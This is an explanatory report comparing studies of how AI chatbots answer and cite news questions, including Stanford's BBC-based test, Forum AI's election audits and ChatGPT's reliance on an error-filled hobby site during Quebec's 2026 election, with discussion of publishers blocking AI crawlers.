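The models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. One question, for example, credited the Heritage Foundation with an estimate that the article attributed to another organisation. On 100 such questions, Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46% and GPT-5 19%. The researchers wrote these questions to be misleading, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers. But people do misremember the news, and may make similar mistakes in their own questions.

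### Why Grok cited the BBC and Claude did not

All the questions came from BBC articles, yet three of the six models cited the BBC in at most 0.2% of their answers. Suzgun and colleagues think law and licensing probably explain this as much as the quality of each company's search does. The BBC disallows AI crawlers in its robots.txt file and has threatened legal action against Perplexity for scraping its articles. A company that respects these restrictions will cite the BBC less, however good its search is.

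Grok has no publicly known agreement with the BBC, according to Stanford HAI, so its higher rate may mean that xAI takes such restrictions less seriously. Suzgun and colleagues cite the security company DataDome, which found that asking Grok to open one page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses. None of the requests was labelled as coming from xAI or Grok.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not have the BBC's server logs, which might show whose crawlers had fetched its pages. Their paper says the difference "likely" reflects legal and technical factors, whereas the summary two of them wrote for Stanford HAI says "almost certainly". The researchers may also have undercounted Gemini's citations of the BBC, because their software could not trace Google's redirect addresses to the original site.

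Claude answered nine in ten questions correctly without ever citing the BBC. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, but most of the facts must have been available on other sites. The BBC's restrictions seem to have affected who got credit for widely covered stories more than what readers learned about them.

### Forum AI's judgments of accuracy, bias and sources

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other subjects. It found that the answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error.

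The 90% figure combines very different faults, as the EBU and BBC's 45% did. If only a factual error counts as failing on accuracy, at least 54% of the election answers failed only on bias or sources. Judgments about bias and sources depend heavily on the standard that Forum AI chose, since people who agree on the date of an election may still disagree on whether an account of it is fair.

In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 15% of all answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. For foreign policy questions, the share was 35%, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Many of the citations were to Chinese outlets such as Xinhua and Global Times. A state outlet can be a good source for its government's position, but Forum AI says the chatbots also cited Chinese outlets on questions where a Chinese perspective was not relevant.

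Forum AI's ranking of the chatbots is quite different from Stanford's. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT scored 91.1% for accuracy, Gemini 75.4%, Claude 58.9% and Grok 57.1%, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. In Stanford's test, Grok 4 had nearly the best score, and GPT-5 did worse than every model except the much older GPT-4o mini.

Neither ranking shows which chatbot is most accurate in general. The two tests involved different tasks, and a chatbot that is good at finding one figure in that day's news could still make mistakes in a long answer about a contested subject. The companies may also have changed their models between February and May.

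Another study from before the American midterm elections, States United's *AI and Elections*, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters. It also found that such tools were becoming more accurate.

### How the results compare with McGill's

The Stanford study came out later, but its researchers finished collecting answers five days before Bridgman and Owen began, so the differences between their results can't be due to newer models. Both teams used APIs rather than the consumer apps.

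| | McGill web-search test | Stanford test | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the questions | 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets | Same-day articles from six BBC services | A wide range of news subjects |
| What the researchers judged | Coverage of the article, naming and linking | Choice of the right answer, and sites cited | Accuracy, bias and choice of sources |
| Credit to the outlet behind the question | 1% to 16%, for generic questions | 0% to 28.5% | Not reported |

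The McGill and Stanford tests both found that chatbots often report facts from a newsroom's article without crediting that newsroom. Their rates are not strictly comparable, because the models in the Stanford test were told to cite their sources, while McGill's generic questions did not ask for sources.

The same companies' models were also best and worst in both studies at finding what an article had reported. In the McGill test, Gemini covered more of the distinctive reporting than any other chatbot, and ChatGPT covered the least. Among the leading models in the Stanford test, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy and GPT-5 the lowest. Suzgun and colleagues trace most errors to search, and search problems could also explain much of ChatGPT's low coverage in the audit.

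Claude's results differ most between the two tests. It credited the originating outlet more often than any other chatbot in the McGill test but never cited the BBC in the Stanford test. The two teams used different Claude models, but a publisher's restrictions would affect both. A ranking of chatbots by how well they credit the news therefore depends partly on which publishers the researchers pick, and Nieman Lab's description of ChatGPT as the worst might not hold for other outlets.

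The error rates can't be compared because McGill measured how often answers diverged from a single article, Stanford counted wrong choices from a list, and Forum AI counted answers with at least one factual error.

The Stanford results are somewhat reassuring for French speakers, because the models did almost as well on French questions from BBC Afrique as on the English ones. But the BBC is a large, well-indexed source, so these results are little help in judging how well chatbots find reporting by a small newsroom in Quebec.

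### ChatGPT's voting advice in Quebec

Bridgman led a study of chatbots during the campaign for Quebec's election on 5 October 2026. Three days after the vote, Bridgman and Owen testified to the House of Commons procedure and House affairs committee, which was beginning its own study of AI and Canada's democratic institutions.

Bridgman estimated that 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information, according to The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026). He said almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their content, so the chatbots were "going elsewhere for information". Owen said that in the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI.

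Social media could not easily make up for the missing news. Before the vote, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Information Environment on the Eve of the 2026 Quebec Election* that Meta still blocked news on Facebook and Instagram, where candidates were most active, while news outlets posted mainly on other platforms. A voter could follow the candidates on Instagram without seeing a news report about them, then ask a chatbot that also had little access to the newsrooms' reports.

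Owen told MPs that neither the site's owner nor the publishers had done anything "nefarious", and that the chatbots' designers had not necessarily done so either. He attributed the problem to a "confluence of events": publishers withdrew their articles, ChatGPT used what remained, and a flawed site happened to be there.

Obvia (2025), a Quebec research group that studies the effects of AI, distinguishes between chatbots that invent false information and those that repeat what they find online. The Quebec case is an example of the second. A chatbot could summarise the hobby site accurately, cite it correctly and still misinform the voter.

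Bridgman's link between the blocking and ChatGPT's choice of source is plausible, but the figures in The Canadian Press' story do not prove it. Someone who asks how to vote probably wants a comparison of the parties, and a site that offers one might rank well even if every newspaper were available. ChatGPT could also have relied on the parties' own platforms. If blocking was the main cause, other chatbots with the same restrictions should have used poor sources too, but the story gives a figure only for ChatGPT.

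*Les réponses des robots conversationnels sur l'actualité au Québec* (White, 2026), a media newsletter, reports a small test from November in which the firm Stellarcast analyzed chatbots' answers about current Quebec news. Among answers that cited sources, 80% cited at least one French-language Quebec outlet when the question was in French, and 34% did when it was in English. These results also complicate the explanation, because they would be surprising if almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots.

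The chatbots may have found the articles through an ordinary search engine or on sites that republish them, or a few outlets that allow crawlers may have supplied most of the citations. Stellarcast's figures also leave out answers with no sources, and White wrote only ten French questions at the firm's request. Those questions were about events such as a hockey trade and a tax increase in Montreal, not about how to vote. The result still suggests that blocking is less complete in practice than Bridgman's description implies.

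### How many voters received false information

Bridgman's 40% is in line with earlier figures. In August, nearly a third of Quebecers told Lavigne and colleagues that they had used chatbots to learn about politics. Use may have risen during the campaign, or the questions may have been worded differently. Bridgman's colleagues also ran weekly surveys, the first of which had 407 respondents and a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points (Media Ecosystem Observatory, *Weekly Update 1*, 2026). If the 40% came from a survey of that size, the true share could be between about 35% and 45%.

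An American poll found much lower interest. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. But that poll asked about people's plans, six months before the vote.

The 39% is harder to interpret. The Canadian Press does not say whether it is a share of answers or of citations, or whether the researchers asked the questions themselves. It also can't be multiplied by the 40% to show that 16% of voters received false information, because it describes ChatGPT's advice and not people. The share of voters who received a false claim from the site would be

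a × c × s × e

where a is the share of voters who asked a chatbot about the election, c is the share of those who asked ChatGPT for voting advice, s is the share of that group who got at least one answer based on the site, and e is the share of those whose answers repeated one of its errors. Only a has a published estimate.

The value of s could be well above 39%. If 39% of answers drew on the site and answers were independent of each other, a voter who asked three questions would have a 77% chance of getting at least one such answer (1 − 0.61³). The value of e could be low if most of the site's errors were on minor points. But Quebec has more than six million registered voters, so even 1% would be over 60,000 people.

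In Owen's words, the events had led to "likely, a large number of people getting false information". That is a reasonable inference, and more careful than The Canadian Press' headline that many voters did get false information.

Voters who receive a false claim also may not believe it or vote because of it. Chatbot users may tend to believe what they read, since 57% of those in Lavigne and colleagues' survey had a fair amount or a lot of confidence in the tools' accuracy, compared with 15% of non-users. But the testimony includes no evidence that the hobby site changed anyone's vote. Agence Science-Presse's *L’IA et les élections* (2026), published on the day of the testimony, concluded that AI-made content had not had the effect on the Quebec election that people had feared.

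### What publishers gain and lose by blocking

Publishers have good reasons to block chatbots. Giving their articles away would weaken their position in licence negotiations, and the McGill web-search test suggests that a newsroom that gave ChatGPT access could expect little credit.

When a news outlet blocks crawlers, how much readers lose depends on what other sources are available. If the BBC blocks them, a chatbot can still answer correctly because dozens of other outlets usually have the same story. A story about a Quebec riding or a town council may have only one or two reliable sources. In the Stanford test, searches that found nothing useful were concentrated among questions about local events and less prominent people.

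Mohsen (2026), in *Why some Ontario voters are turning to AI chatbots*, describes a Toronto lawyer who faced this problem in the October 2026 municipal election. The lawyer's longtime councillor was retiring, and the lawyer was unfamiliar with all ten candidates to replace him. The lawyer asked Claude for the top five in the polls and their policies on bike lanes, housing and property taxes. Few sources besides local newsrooms would compare candidates on such questions. If those newsrooms all block chatbots, the best source a chatbot can find may be a campaign website or an amateur's guide.

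No single publisher can do much about this. A newspaper that opened its site to chatbots would improve their answers, but it would give away its work while its competitors still protected theirs. If every newspaper stayed closed, chatbot users would get worse information, even though no publisher intended that.

Someone could also exploit the gap deliberately, as the Conservative MP Blaine Calkins suggested after Owen's testimony: "If that can happen by accident, imagine what could happen potentially on purpose." *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, a 2026 opinion article in The Next Web, describes how propaganda can fill the space when a story has little original coverage, and a chatbot may then treat it as a proper source. Forum AI's figures on state-controlled media are consistent with this, but Forum AI did not show that the chatbots cited those outlets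 because they couldn't access better ones.

Publishers can allow AI companies partial access to their sites. OpenAI uses different crawlers for training and search, so a newsroom can block the training crawler and allow the search crawler. It can also open only certain pages during a campaign, such as its guides to candidates and party platforms. The broadcasters in the EBU test lifted their blocks temporarily, which shows that temporary access is practical. However, the newsroom would be providing some of its most useful election coverage for free, and ChatGPT might still use another site instead.

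AI companies can also influence which sources their chatbots use. ChatGPT doesn't have to rely on a hobby site when a publisher blocks it from reading a newspaper. OpenAI could rank such sites lower, direct voters to the parties' platforms and the election agency, or have ChatGPT tell users that it can't reach most of the province's news outlets.
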